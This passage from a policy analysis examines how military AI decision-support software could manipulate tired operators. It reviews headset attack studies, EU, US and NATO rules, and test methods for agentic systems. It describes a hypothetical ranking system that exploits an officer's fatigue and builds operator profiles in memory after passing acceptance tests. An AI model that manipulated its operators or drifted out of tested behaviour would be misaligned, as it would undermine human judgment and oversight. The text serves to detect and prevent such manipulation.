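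Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more detailed result in *CAESAR*, a DARPA-funded project whose researchers include VeriPro's co-leader at George Washington University. They built a headset game in which pairs of players rescue hostages from a five-floor building. The software can launch several kinds of attack. One, aimed at the players' status, records their gaze and head movements and sends them to a server, which shows that an ordinary app with the usual permissions can collect this data. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use the data to exploit a player's condition.

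They tested delays in the display on 22 people in 11 pairs. The table gives the results in the order the pairs visited the floors.

| Floor | Added delay | Rescues timed | Average time per rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 56 seconds |
| 2 | 17 ms | 15 | 62 seconds |
| 3 | 62 ms | 30 | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 9 ms | 21 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 25 ms | 28 | 35 seconds |

The pairs did best under the two longest delays. Zhu and colleagues suggest that players adapted by starting rescues sooner. But everyone played the floors in the same order, beginning with no delay, so practice could account for much of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues think practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because their statistical tests found significant differences between the delays, but practice could also have produced those differences. The experiment cannot establish whether delay helped,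 harmed or made no difference.

Attacks on perception have produced clearer effects. *Is It Real?* (2026) tested four attacks on 26 people wearing Apple's Vision Pro. The attacks exploited confusion between virtual and physical objects, and each changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of participants. Noticing an attack was not enough to stop people from acting on it. If the same is true of an officer using a screen, warning her that the system might be manipulating her would be a weak substitute for keeping her data from it.

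### The EU's bans and the military exclusion

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several practices that resemble the manipulation of operators. Suppose the watch officer worked in a civilian ambulance control room and the software moved urgent calls down her list whenever she was tired.

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation might well apply. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else, such as the patient. The ban also covers techniques that have this effect without having it as their objective, so it may cover software that learned to manipulate during training,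 though lawyers could dispute whether such software used a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

A second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, fits her case less well because it covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An officer's debts might fall under the last category, but tiredness and reluctance to wake a superior are not listed.

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and cites systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The control room could therefore monitor her for fatigue without relying on the exception. Monitoring her for stress would be harder to justify, because under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines the safety exception does not cover general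 monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it would not apply to software that inferred her mood from the content of her e-mails.

The distinction between fatigue and emotion makes sense for accident prevention, but it offers little protection against manipulation. The watch officer's system exploited fatigue, which the Act's ban on inferring emotions still allows it to estimate.

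None of these bans covers AI that an armed force uses exclusively for military purposes. The exclusion applies whoever carries out the activity, including a contractor. A company that sells the same fatigue monitor to airlines must comply with the Act for that use. An EU member state would have to rely on its own law or on conditions in the purchase contract to apply similar limits in a command post.

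### US and NATO policy

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. But the directive sets no specific limit on what software may record or infer about those operators, and it may not apply at all to a system that only ranks reports.

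The directive's general requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force could still support an objection to manipulation, because an officer whose software exploits her tiredness is hardly exercising that judgment. But a tester would need something more specific to check, such as a rule that the same reports must produce the same list for every officer.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI (2020) and NATO's six principles of responsible use (2021) are similarly broad. Both include governability, which covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. Neither has a specific rule on data about operators' stress, fatigue or personality. NATO's principles refer to human rights law, and national privacy laws may add protections. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the disclosure of many personal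 records but lets officials use records they need for their duties. A headquarters could cite that exception to justify connecting the duty roster to its decision-support system.

Research has stricter rules than routine monitoring. DARPA required ICS teams to get approval from an ethics board and a Pentagon office before experimenting on people. A headquarters that recorded the same eye movements for operational reasons would generally not need that approval, because it would not be doing research.

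### Testing a system's effect on its operator

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 documented practices to examine how much confidence such testing can justify.

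Richard and colleagues identify supervision by the operator as the largest gap. An operator needs to understand what the system is doing, have time to intervene and not have too much to watch. They did not assess whether existing tests measure these things well, because their review did not include the methods for studying people that this would have required. Their paper is therefore not evidence that armed forces never run such tests. It also relies on public sources, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and classified work may fill some of the gaps.

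Even a good test of supervision could miss a system that treats tired officers differently. To detect the difference, testers would have to vary the officer's condition, or the system's information about it, and keep everything else the same.

Memory makes the timing of tests important too. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI agent keeps the operational picture up to date from one watch to the next and passes on its own inferences without separating them from what it observed. Its memory could also come to hold inferences about the officers. A system might pass its acceptance tests with an empty memory, then build an operator model over the following months. Nobody would have changed the software, so under current practice nothing would prompt a new test.

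Richard and colleagues describe several methods that testers could adapt. One changes an agent's memory while keeping its surroundings and tools the same. Testers could replay the report about the trucks with a tired officer's record, then with a rested officer's, and compare the lists. Another method runs a frozen copy of the approved system on a sample of the live inputs. If the two versions began to rank reports differently, investigators could look for the cause in what the live system had learned. Logs would record whether the live system had opened the roster, but they could not establish that the roster changed the ranking.

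These comparisons need many runs because an AI agent may give different answers to the same input. If the report about the trucks came first in 90% of runs with the rested profile and 80% with the tired one, testers would need about 200 runs with each profile to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Software can do these runs without taking any officer off duty. A trial with people would then have to measure how much the change in the list affected their decisions.

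Richard and colleagues also recommend recording when operators reject recommendations, and why. Comparing those records between day and night shifts could provide an early sign of manipulation. Fewer rejections at night would not prove it, since tired officers may check less.

### Keeping the warning and limiting its use

Banning all fatigue estimates would eliminate the warning that an officer is exhausted, but the software that ranks her reports does not need that warning.

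The simplest arrangement is a separate monitor that sends its result to the officer and a supervisor, keeps the raw measurements on the device and deletes them after the shift. The supervisor could then arrange relief or add a second officer. The headquarters should keep the data out of promotion files, because officers who feared for their careers would have a reason to defeat the monitor.

This separation would prevent the software from moving urgent reports up the screen for a tired officer. However, a headquarters could get much of that benefit by putting every report of civilians near a target at the top for everyone, at all hours, since a display designed for a tired officer will usually suit a rested one as well. The loss is greater for measures that are too disruptive to apply all the time, such as silencing routine messages, but a supervisor could switch those on by hand.

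The ranking software would still receive clicks and response times. To make it harder to build a profile of each officer, the headquarters could have everyone on watch share one account in the software and, between shifts, clear its memory of their behaviour. A separate log, which the software could not read, would record who made each decision. Clearing the memory might also remove useful context about the operation, so staff would have to store facts about the battlefield separately from records of how officers use the screen.

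These measures would not stop a system that manipulates everyone in the same way, or one that guesses from the time of day that an officer is tired. In the second case, a fixed rule about what appears first on the screen protects the officer better than withholding information about her from the system.
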